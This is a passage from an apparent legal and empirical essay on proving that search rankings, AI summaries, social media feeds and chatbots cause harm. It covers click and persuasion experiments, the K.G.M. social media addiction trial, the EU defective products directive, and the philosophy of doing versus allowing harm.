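Other experiments suggest that order works mainly by determining which pages people open. In *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), Draws, Tintarev and colleagues concluded that order itself may not explain the manipulation effect. Their exploratory analysis suggested that people adopt the majority view among the results they examine. If so, a user who opens the "safe" page and then two warnings would tend to believe the warnings. In *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), participants saw results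 in either the most or the least biased order. The degree of bias predicted how far their opinions moved, but only when they clicked through to an article.

*Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) followed 1,321 participants as each made three searches on a debated topic. Most of the change in attitude happened during the first search, so a second may come too late to correct its effect.

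### AI summaries and the pages people no longer open

A summary that stops people from opening pages could matter a lot if they form beliefs from the pages they open. The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). In March 2025, 900 US adults let Pew track their browsing, which included 68,879 distinct Google searches. Pew reran the searches in April and found an AI summary for 18% of them. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

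Google called Pew's methodology flawed and its set of searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025). One weakness is that Pew had to infer which users saw a summary, because summaries could have changed between March and April. Another is that Google shows summaries more often for some searches than others. Pew found them for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of those with one or two words. Someone who asks a simple question might not have clicked on anything even without a summary.

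Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalyzed the Pew data and found that the gap remained after controlling for the length and form of each search and for each person's habits. But they declined to make a causal claim because the summaries were not randomly assigned.

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) randomly assigned whether people saw Google's AI summaries. They paid people to install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 users the extension removed the summaries and moved the other results up, while 396 users saw Google as normal. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure. The two groups made 70,132 searches.

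| Type of search | Measure | Summary visible | Summary hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google supplied a summary | Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google supplied a summary | Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Summary at the top of the page | Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Summary lower down | Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Google supplied no summary | Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |

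The last row is a check on the method, because the extension had no summary to hide in those searches. The two groups behaved almost identically. Where summaries appeared, they reduced clicks by 38%, a figure that Agarwal (2026) later revised to 39.8%. The whole effect came from summaries at the top of the page. But Google decides where each summary goes, so questions with a summary at the top may differ from the others.

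In the drug example, these averages mean that a summary stops users from opening any outside page in about 18 of 100 searches. If the summary is a wrong "yes, it is safe", these users lose a chance to find one of the eight warnings. Not opening a page protects them if the summary contains a warning and the "safe" page ranks first. In more than half of searches, users would not have opened a page even without a summary, so most users had only the wording on the results page to rely on.

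Agarwal and Sen found no change in clicks or satisfaction, but they did not measure what people believed. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, tested belief with an older kind of written answer, the short answer box that Google began placing above its results in 2014. They showed 421 American voters search results that favoured one of two candidates from an Australian election, and half also saw a box that favoured the same candidate. Across this experiment and a second one, answer boxes shifted voting preferences by as much as 38.6%, a relative increase like those in Epstein and Li's experiments. The boxes could also reduce the time people spent searching and the number of results they clicked.

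In the first experiment, the results below the box favoured the same candidate, so either could have caused a shift among people who saw both. In another of their experiments, a single answer from an imitation of Amazon's Alexa voice assistant shifted preferences by more than 40%, again in relative terms. Both the boxes and the spoken answers favoured a candidate whom participants knew little about. These results support the idea that a short answer can sway an uninformed person, but they are weaker evidence about a cautious AI summary that cites sources and tells people to ask a doctor.

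### Reordering social media feeds

Feeds raise a different problem because people use them for years and see thousands of items. The largest early experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, published the results in 2023. The researchers replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. These users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments that reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on attitudes.

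A later experiment on X offers an explanation. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. The results depended on which feed people had used before. Among those who had been on the chronological feed, a switch to the algorithm moved political opinions in a conservative direction:

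- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
- They were 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively.

The estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for policy priorities runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points. Party identification and hostility between parties did not change. Among people already using the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these opinions.

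The researchers think that this is partly because people who switched to the algorithm started following conservative activists, and that users keep following such accounts after the algorithm is turned off. The old algorithm therefore still affects the chronological feed. Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same user depending on whether the baseline is turning the algorithm off now or never having turned it on. An operator could truthfully report that removing its ranking today changes nobody's mind, even if the ranking changed minds last year. Only 24% of the participants had been using the chronological feed, which they had to choose actively, and they may respond differently from other people.

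Researchers can also leave the algorithm on and change how it treats particular posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, did this on X during the 2024 US election campaign. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. It moved those posts down for some users and added more of them for others. The extension changed feeds for the last seven days of the ten-day study, which 1,256 people completed. Afterwards, participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 points colder.

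The extension cut exposure to these posts by 91% in the first group, but this produced only a small change in how people felt. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but the researchers detected no difference in emotions in the survey after the experiment.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer and larger test, which assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit to a control group or to one of five new rankings for six months. Some rankings promoted posts that both parties would probably like, and another added news from reliable sources. Pooled, the five rankings reduced hostility between parties by about 0.03 standard deviations, a very small shift compared with how widely people's answers vary. The researchers found no effect on well-being or on support for partisan violence. The test changed rankings only on desktop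 computers, and many people also use these platforms on their phones, so the effect of a platform-wide change could be larger.

### Separating the algorithm from the user's own choices

What users click and whom they follow partly determine what their feed shows. In a lawsuit, an operator will say that the user went looking for the material. Researchers can test this claim in several ways.

The simplest method is to compare two feeds for the same person at the same moment. Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that participants would see in each feed. Posts by news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed, posts by political activists 27% more often, and conservative posts about 20% more often. These differences come from the algorithm, because the person's past behaviour is the same in both feeds.

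Simulated accounts extend the comparison over time. An auditor copies a real user's viewing history into two software-controlled accounts. One then watches what the real user watched next, while the other follows the system's recommendations. If the second account drifts towards extreme videos faster than the first, the recommendations are leading it there. If it drifts back to ordinary videos, the user was seeking out the extreme ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, earlier research on Google's search engine and YouTube found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which a system shows people more and more of what they already agree with. This method can only measure exposure, because simulated accounts have no opinions and cannot be hurt.

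In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) found that people's biased ways of searching and systems' focus on relevance can together reinforce what people already believe. They found this across topics that included health and finance, and on services that included Google and ChatGPT. Someone who hopes to take both drugs, for example, might search for "drug A drug B safe together", and a system that matches those words closely will find pages that say so. Changing the algorithm worked better than trying to change how users searched, which suggests that a system can make a difference even when the user's wording is part of the problem.

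### What the persuasion experiments imply for ranking

Two studies from 2026 seem at first to disagree about how easily AI changes people's minds. The earlier one, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), reports four experiments in which a total of 6,923 people held text conversations with either an AI model or a human persuader. In the opinion experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and had paid time to prepare, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

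In November, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of persuasion hidden in everyday chatbot use. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) in one group, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

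The researchers treated one survey question as a vote for or against a monthly payment. The eight weeks of covert argument moved the result by about 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

Both studies found that a sustained conversation about a topic can change minds. Covert persuasion had a weak effect partly because it seldom happened. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the argument, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy. On the full attitude scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations. Being in the covert group raised the chance of at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those it reached was about 0.07 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.51). That is about a fifth of the 0.36 produced by the open conversation.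 The covert messages were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

The persuasion in a ranked list comes from its pages and posts, and the system influences which ones reach the reader. The strength of that influence probably depends on who raises the subject. Like the covert chatbot's message, a political post in a feed is short and arrives among unrelated things the user did not ask about. This similarity may help explain why the covert chatbot and the new feeds tested by Stray, Baker and colleagues both shifted attitudes by about 0.03 standard deviations, although the studies measured different attitudes.

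Search is closer to the open conversation in one respect, because the user has raised the subject and wants an answer. The system doesn't have to find an opening, which was the covert chatbot's main difficulty. A user in the drug example will read something about drug A and drug B within seconds. Velez and colleagues say that drawing on biased sources could have larger effects than they observed. The shift of about 13 percentage points in Epstein and Li's experiment on AI is consistent with this, though the setting was artificial.

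Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and that accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones. Participants were poor at telling the two apart. If the same is true of reading, a list with three pages repeating the same falsehood at the top could be more persuasive than a list with one such page. This is a guess, since reading three web pages differs from talking with one partner, but it would fit Draws and colleagues' finding that people adopt the majority view among the results they examine.

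How long an effect lasts matters more for some injuries than for others. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline hardly matters in the drug example, because someone only has to hold the belief for one evening to take two pills. An injury that develops over months, such as an eating disorder, would need a lasting effect or continued exposure. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* argues that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can cause increasingly large shifts, but Velez and colleagues saw no clear growth over their eight weeks. Feeds may have more lasting effects when they lead people to follow new accounts, as in the experiment on X.

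### From belief to conduct and injury

Conduct is harder to study than opinion, and most studies have measured low-stakes actions, such as clicking, scrolling, following an account or spending a little more or less time on a platform. In the experiment where acting had the clearest cost, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and people who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more than the control group. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect.

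Giving away part of a bonus is still very different from taking a risk with one's own body. Fear could make people check a medical answer more carefully than a political one, or illness could make them quicker to accept it. An expert who applies an effect on opinion from one of these experiments to a patient's decision to take a drug is therefore assuming something the experiment did not test.

None of these experiments counted people who were hurt. The closest measures were the survey questions on well-being and on support for partisan violence, and support for violence is an attitude. Part of the reason is arithmetic. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

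n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

people. In the drug example, comparing 30 hospitalisations per 10,000 with 6 requires about 4,900 people in each group. Comparing 30 with 20, the rate for people with no system at all, requires about 39,000 in each group. Every one of them would have to be asking about this pair of drugs. The experiment by Stray, Baker and colleagues had 9,386 participants across six groups, and they were ordinary social media users with no shared medical question. An ethics board would also be very unlikely to let researchers show false medical advice to patients who have the pills at home.

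For some links in the causal chain, researchers can use other evidence. Doctors know a good deal about how often dangerous drug combinations put people in hospital, so a court does not need an experiment on search engines for that step. Operators also change their systems in ways that create natural comparisons. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) used the introduction of Google's AI summaries to estimate their effect on visits to hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia articles. Researchers could study hospital admissions before and after a similar change, with far more people than in any experiment. But other things change at the same time, and admission records do not show which patients had read a summary.

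## Proving the effect in one person's case

A patient who sues an operator has to prove both general causation (this kind of output can cause this kind of harm) and specific causation (it did so here). In the drug example, general causation is easier to prove. Doctors can explain how the two drugs interact, and the experiments on search rankings suggest that undecided readers tend to move towards the view they find at the top. Specific causation is harder to prove because 20 in 10,000 people end up in hospital even without the system. A blood test can confirm that the drugs made a patient ill, but not whether the patient would have taken them after seeing a different list.

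### From group rates to one patient

Group rates can narrow the question. The relative risk, or RR, is the rate of harm with the output divided by the rate under the baseline. The probability of causation, which is the chance that a harmed person would have escaped the harm under the baseline, has a minimum value:

probability of causation ≥ 1 − 1/RR

To see why, imagine that the same 10,000 users could live through the evening twice, once with the "safe" page first and once with a warning first. Thirty go to hospital when the "safe" page is first, and six when the warning is. At most six of the thirty would have gone either way, so at least 24 went because of the order of the pages. A patient picked at random from the thirty has at least a 24 in 30 chance, or 0.80, of being one of those 24. The formula gives the same answer, since RR is 30 ÷ 6 = 5 and 1 − 1/5 = 0.80.

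| Baseline | Hospitalisations per 10,000 under the baseline | RR | Minimum probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning first | 6 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Reasonable care (a warning first nine times in ten) | 8.4 | 3.6 | 0.72 |
| The twelve pages in random order | 14 | 2.1 | 0.53 |
| No system at all | 20 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Random order after sellers add twelve copies of the "safe" page | 22 | 1.4 | 0.27 |

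"More likely than not" means a probability above 0.5, which these rates guarantee only when RR is above 2. A patient with no other evidence would therefore win if the court compared the list with a warning, win narrowly if it compared the list with a random order, and lose if it compared the list with no system. The patient and the list are the same in every row, and the claim fails in the last row only because sellers flooded the web with copies, which seems a poor reason to reject it. A baseline of reasonable care reduces this problem, because a careful operator would presumably try to filter out the copies.

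The formula assumes that the two groups are alike apart from the output. If they differ in another way that affects the harm, the comparison is confounded. For example, people who see the "safe" page first may have typed "drug A drug B safe together" because they had already decided to take both. Suppose their rate of harm would have been 18 per 10,000 even if they had seen a warning first. An expert who compares their actual rate of 30 with the rate of 6 among more cautious users will report 0.80. The correct comparison is between 30 and 18, which gives 0.40. Experiments that assign lists at random avoid this error, but an expert who has only an operator's ordinary records has to correct for it.

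The minimum equals the actual probability of causation only if the output protects nobody. The "safe" page might protect some people compared with no system, because it could be wrong about the combination but right that nobody should double the dose. Suppose this advice saves 8 of the 20 people who would have gone to hospital without the system. Then only 12 of the 30 patients would have gone anyway, and the other 18 are there because of the list, so the probability of causation is 18 ÷ 30 = 0.60 rather than 0.33. An RR below 2 therefore doesn't prove that the output probably made no difference to a given patient. If an operator defends its list by showing that it protected some people, that evidence raises the probability that the list caused each patient's harm.

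Even an exact figure is an average over users. Suppose half of the users open the top page, and the rate of harm is 54 per 10,000 among those who open the "safe" page and 6 among those who don't, so the overall rate is still 30. If a warning at the top would have given both halves a rate of 6, the probability of causation is 1 − 6/54 = 0.89 for a patient who opened the page and zero for one who didn't. The overall figure of 1 − 6/30 = 0.80 is wrong for both, so a record of whether a patient opened the page can be better evidence in that patient's case than a large study.

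### The K.G.M. trial

The first US social media addiction case to reach a jury centered on individual evidence of this kind rather than a calculated probability. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M., said she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that she told the jury she was on social media "all day long" as a child. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap for negligence and for failing to warn her. She argued that features such as infinite scroll (a feed with no end), autoplay and notifications had addicted her, and that the addiction worsened her depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. Her lawyers focused on these features because Section 230 protects companies from liability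 for what users post.

All four companies asked the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to end the case before trial, arguing in part that K.G.M. could not prove causation. The Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) refused. For general causation, K.G.M. relied on an expert witness, Dr Bagot, who had concluded that features such as autoplay could cause harms like hers. For specific causation, Kuhl relied mostly on K.G.M.'s own testimony that autoplay had contributed to her addiction, that TikTok's endless scrolling had interfered with her sleep, and that social media had contributed to her anxiety and depression. Kuhl reasoned that a jury could conclude that Snapchat's features had harmed K.G.M., because she had used the app and an expert thought its features could cause such harms.

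This allows a jury to move from "can cause" to "did cause" with little further proof. In the drug example, the same reasoning would let all thirty patients win, including those whom the list did not affect. But Kuhl was only deciding whether a jury should hear the evidence, and she called causation a complicated question for jurors to resolve.

The defendants offered other explanations. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, pointed out that K.G.M. had mental health problems before she used the app. At trial, Meta and YouTube blamed divorce and verbal abuse in her family, trouble at school and social struggles (Yuan, 2026, *Meta, YouTube must pay $6m in Calif. damages over youth's mental health*). Meta added that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube cited its own records, which showed that she had averaged about one minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short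 videos, since the feed launched in 2020. That is only about 30 hours over five years, but it leaves out ordinary YouTube videos, which she had watched since she was six and which also play automatically.

On the failure-to-warn claim, the parties disagreed about the baseline. The companies argued that a warning would have changed nothing, since neither K.G.M. nor her mother had read the terms of service. K.G.M.'s expert said that an effective warning would be large and prominent, so the right comparison was with a notice that a parent would see. K.G.M.'s mother testified that if she had known the dangers, she "would have never given K.G.M. a phone". People are unreliable judges of what they would have done, particularly after a child has been hurt, but jurors could take that into account.

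After a five-week trial and nine days of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube liable on 25 March 2026. It answered yes to the question "Was YouTube's negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?" on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, and gave the same answer about YouTube's failure to warn. It also found that Meta's negligence was a substantial factor. The vote was 10 to 2, according to the plaintiff's lawyers. Jurors awarded $3 million in compensation, of which Meta owed $2.1 million and YouTube $900,000, and the same amounts again in punitive damages, for a total of $6 million.

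A substantial factor is one that contributes to harm in more than a trivial way. The plaintiff has to persuade the jury that the factor probably contributed, but not that it outweighed everything else. This weakened the defence's evidence about K.G.M.'s family, because a divorce and an endless feed can both contribute to the same depression. Similarly, social media could have contributed even though her therapists hadn't called it "the cause".

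The test also suits her injury better than the formula does. A relative risk is based on how many people have a condition, so it misses the harm to someone whose depression goes from mild to severe. But the jury did not have to say on the form which feature harmed her, how much of her illness it accounted for, or what design YouTube should have used instead. The 70/30 split divides the award between the companies and does not measure how much of her illness came from their apps.

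Bloomberg Law's *Causation in Social Media Torts Won't Flummox Courts* (2026) predicts that causation will be messier to prove in these cases than it was against tobacco companies, but that courts will manage. Smokers also had existing illnesses and other risk factors, but when an exposure makes a disease ten times as common, the probability of causation is at least 0.90, so individual differences matter less. The feed experiments described earlier found no effect close to that size. But they lasted six months at most and did not test heavy use from early childhood, so they are weak evidence against K.G.M.'s claim as well.

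### Separating the feed from what it shows

Meta and Google asked Kuhl to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, and she refused on 9 June 2026. According to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, she found substantial evidence that Meta's design features had caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". She reached a similar conclusion about YouTube. Insurance Journal reported her view that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices, and that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. She was reviewing whether the evidence could support the verdict, which is easier to show than that the verdict was correct.

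According to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP, Meta objected that K.G.M.'s addiction came from other people's messages, likes and photos. The content was necessary, since nobody would become addicted to an empty feed, but the design may have been necessary too. If the harm required both an endless feed and posts worth scrolling through, removing either would have prevented it, so each passes the but-for test. Kuhl made a related point before the trial, citing a California appeal court's observation that courts have refused to grant immunity merely because a claim would not exist without someone else's content.

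"Regardless of the content" could mean that the particular posts did not matter, because any reasonably interesting mix would have kept K.G.M. scrolling, or that the posts contributed nothing. The second claim is much harder to believe, but the verdict needs only the first, and how plausible that is depends on the injury. Lost sleep probably depends more on hours of use than on what is on the screen, while insecurity about appearance seems likelier to depend on the pictures. If pictures caused part of K.G.M.'s distress, jurors who set content aside had no obvious way to subtract that part.

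For some features, an experiment could separate the effect of design from the effect of content. Researchers could show the same posts to two groups, one with an endless feed and one with pages that end, and compare how long people stay. This would not work for a ranking algorithm, because changing the algorithm changes which posts people see. The argument for separating design from content is therefore strongest for infinite scroll and autoplay and weakest for the choice and order of items.

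That limits how much the case helps people who act on false information. The patient in the drug example was hurt by what the "safe" page claimed, and would not have been injured if the same program had put a correct page first. The patient therefore can't argue that the harm would have happened whatever the content.

Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July 2026 and YouTube filed one on 13 July, with detailed arguments to follow, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". This is compatible with the verdict if it means that no app is the only cause. If an appeal court accepts the objection about content, K.G.M. could lose her award without any court having found that the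 apps did not harm her.

### How rules of proof change the result

The patient in the drug example would need to know what the system displayed, in what order, what the user opened and when, and which version of the model was running. The operator has most of this information. Without it, the patient may be unable to show whether they are among the users whose probability of causation is 0.89 or those for whom it is zero. An operator's records can also help the defence, as YouTube's viewing data did.

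Rules about which evidence is admissible can decide a case before anyone weighs the evidence. Google and ByteDance tried and failed to exclude Dr Bagot's expert testimony, which Kuhl relied on in sending K.G.M.'s claims against YouTube, TikTok and Snap to trial. In a smaller dispute, Meta argued that several of its affiliates had no part in running Instagram, but its proof was its own written answers to the plaintiffs' questions. California law doesn't let a party use such answers in its own favour, so the affiliates stayed in the case.

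The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products will soon make proof easier for some claimants. It replaces a law from 1985 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In some situations, the court must presume part of what they would otherwise have to prove.

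| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is of a kind that typically goes with the defect | The defect caused the damage |
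| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

A defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. To obtain evidence, a claimant needs enough facts to make the claim plausible. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and they can protect trade secrets. Defendants can request evidence too, so an operator might ask to see the patient's browsing history.

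Suppose the operator in the drug example refuses to hand over its logs. The court then presumes that the system was defective, but the refusal doesn't by itself create a presumption of causation. To obtain one, the patient would argue that hospitalisation after a dangerous combination is typical of a system that gives wrong medical answers. The directive presumes causation on this ground where a claimant has "established" the defect, and a defendant could dispute whether a presumed defect qualifies. The operator could also dispute whether it failed to disclose evidence at all, since the law firm Freshfields notes that the directive does not clarify when a defendant has done so.

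The presumption for difficult cases may matter more for AI. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who could prove the causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. Such a claimant needs to show only that the defect is a likely cause. The preamble contrasts this with national standards that often require a high degree of probability, but it gives no figure for "likely". A probability of 0.80 might fall short of a strict national standard and still count as likely. A probability of 0.33 would probably meet neither standard, so claimants still have to argue about the baseline.

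Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so the natural baseline is a system that meets this standard. A product is not defective just because a better one exists, which counts against using the best possible list as the baseline. Manufacturers also cannot make a defective product safe by adding warnings, so a note that AI answers "can make mistakes" should not be enough to show that a system meets the standard.

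It is less certain whether the directive covers a wrong answer. Its preamble excludes information, such as the content of media files and e-books. The "safe" page is information, so the patient would have to argue that the defect lay in the ranking program that put it first. The argument looks easier when the software itself wrote "yes, it is safe". The operator could reply that a sentence is information no matter who or what wrote it, and the directive is unclear on this point.

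The law covers free services if a company supplies them commercially. The harms it covers are death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or to data not used for professional purposes. A user who only lost money by following bad investment advice would have no claim under it.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 law unless someone substantially modifies them. An update generally counts as a substantial modification only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and also alters or increases the danger. Search engines and chatbots change constantly, so courts will probably have to decide which updates qualify.

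Each member state also has to write the directive into national law, and not all are ready. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's consultation on a draft ended on 12 November and that the government had not sent parliament a bill by 4 December. Claimants generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so an Austrian patient may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

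The EU has no separate regime for harm that AI causes through someone's fault. The European Commission proposed one but formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026). In October 2026, EU lawmakers were still divided over reviving AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Patients whose claims fall outside the directive therefore depend on each country's ordinary law, including its rules on who must prove causation and how convincingly.

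## What separates doing harm from allowing it

A person's conduct can make a difference to an injury whether they did the harm or only allowed it. If one person holds a swimmer's head under water and a second person declines to throw a rope to another swimmer who is drowning, both may pass the but-for test, since each swimmer would have lived if the person involved had acted differently. Most people think that holding the head under needs a much stronger justification than withholding the rope. The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing is the general view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

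The philosopher Philippa Foot defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm with two stories in *Killing and Letting Die*. In Rescue I, people in a jeep are hurrying to save five others from the tide when they hear that one more person is in danger somewhere else. They may drive on, though that person will die. In Rescue II, the one person is trapped on the narrow road ahead and is in no danger except from the jeep. Most people think the rescuers may not drive over that person, although driving on would save five people and leave one dead in both stories.

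Intention does not explain the difference, since the rescuers want nobody to die in either story. Whether someone moves or keeps still does not explain it either. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, points out that an actor who fails to turn up generally spoils the performance and doesn't merely allow it to be spoiled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes the opposite case, in which a donor acts by calling a lawyer to cancel a payment but seems only to allow the starving child to die.

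### Foot: starting a sequence or letting it run

Foot treats a harm as the result of a sequence of events, the kind a coroner describes when reporting a cause of death. An agent does harm by starting the sequence, or by keeping one going that would otherwise have stopped. An agent who forbears to prevent harm lets a sequence run when they could stop it, like someone who ignores a leaking tap. An agent who enables harm removes an obstacle holding the sequence back, like someone who pulls out a plug. Foot counts both forbearing and enabling as ways of allowing harm. In Rescue II, driving on would start a fatal sequence, while in Rescue I some other disaster already threatens the person the rescuers leave behind.

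Foot admits that we cannot always pick out a single sequence of events. Her example is a traveller who sets off into the desert after one enemy has bored a hole in his water barrel and another has filled it with brine.

The philosopher Warren Quinn objected that people can allow harm when no threat exists yet. In his example, a man usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace before it goes out. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies of cold. The man allows the death, but it seems odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger when the man left. In her survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Fiona Woollard replies that what should matter is whether the sequence is independent of the agent, not the order of events. But she concedes that this cannot mean causal independence, because a harm that someone allows does depend on what they do. She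 also concedes that Foot never explained what else it could mean.

Foot's category of enabling is more problematic. Jeff McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* examines cases in which someone withdraws protection. In one, a man jumps from a burning building towards a firefighter's safety net, and his enemy takes the net away. On the usual reading of Foot, the enemy has only removed an obstacle to a fall already under way and so has allowed the death, but most people would say he killed the man.

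### Bennett: how else the agent could have behaved

Jonathan Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, wanted to draw the line without relying on any moral judgment. Ordinary words do not allow this. Whether I "killed" a houseplant by not watering it depends largely on whether watering it was my job. Bennett also distrusted talk of removing obstacles, because he could find nothing in the objective world that matched it. He used three stories in which a vehicle goes over a cliff:

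- In A, John pushes the vehicle and starts it rolling.
- In B, the vehicle is already rolling towards a rock that would stop it, and John kicks the rock away.
- In C, the vehicle is already rolling, and John does not put a nearby rock in its path.

Foot's account groups B with C, because John removes an obstacle in B. Bennett groups B with A. Bennett considers all the ways John could have moved at that moment. If most of them would have saved the vehicle, it was destroyed because of something John did, and if most would not have saved it, it was destroyed because of something he did not do.

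There are infinitely many ways to move, so Bennett compares movements that are equally specific, such as drifting north-east at 5 miles an hour and south-west at 7, each within the same margins. Suppose John's possible movements fall into 1,000 equally specific kinds. If 20 of them would dislodge the rock in B and doom the vehicle, he is on the "did" side of the line. If 20 would push the rock into place in C and save the vehicle, the other 980 would doom it, and he is on the "did not" side. Inventing a positive-sounding verb for leaving a rock where it is would not change the result.

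The test gives strange results for people who keep still. Suppose Henry stays motionless in a sealed room full of metallic dust, and the dust settles and closes an electric circuit, setting off an explosion that kills Bill. Almost any movement would have saved Bill, so the test counts Henry as doing harm, though many people would say that he merely let Bill die. Bennett accepts this result, and later supported it with the example of someone who suffocates another person by sitting on her chest and not moving.

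The test's result is harder to accept in a counterexample from Frances Howard-Snyder, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An assassin called Sassan shoots Victor dead while a second assassin, Baxter, watches, ready to shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Most of the ways Sassan could have moved would have ended in Victor's death, so the test implies that Sassan allowed the death. Bennett replied that Sassan did make Victor die at that exact moment. Howard-Snyder then changed the story so that Baxter's bullet would have killed Victor at the same instant.

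Sassan's shot is a case of preemption, like Suzy's rock. In her survey, Woollard blames a hidden assumption, which she rejects, that anyone who does or allows harm must make the difference to whether it happens.

### Quinn: the most direct contribution

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, asks whether the part of the agent's conduct that most directly explains the harm is an action or a failure to act. He calls the first harmful positive agency and the second harmful negative agency. In Rescue I, the rescuers are driving when the person elsewhere dies, but their driving explains the death only by explaining why they did not help, so their agency is negative. In Sassan's case, the most direct contribution is pulling the trigger, so the agency is positive whether or not Baxter is present.

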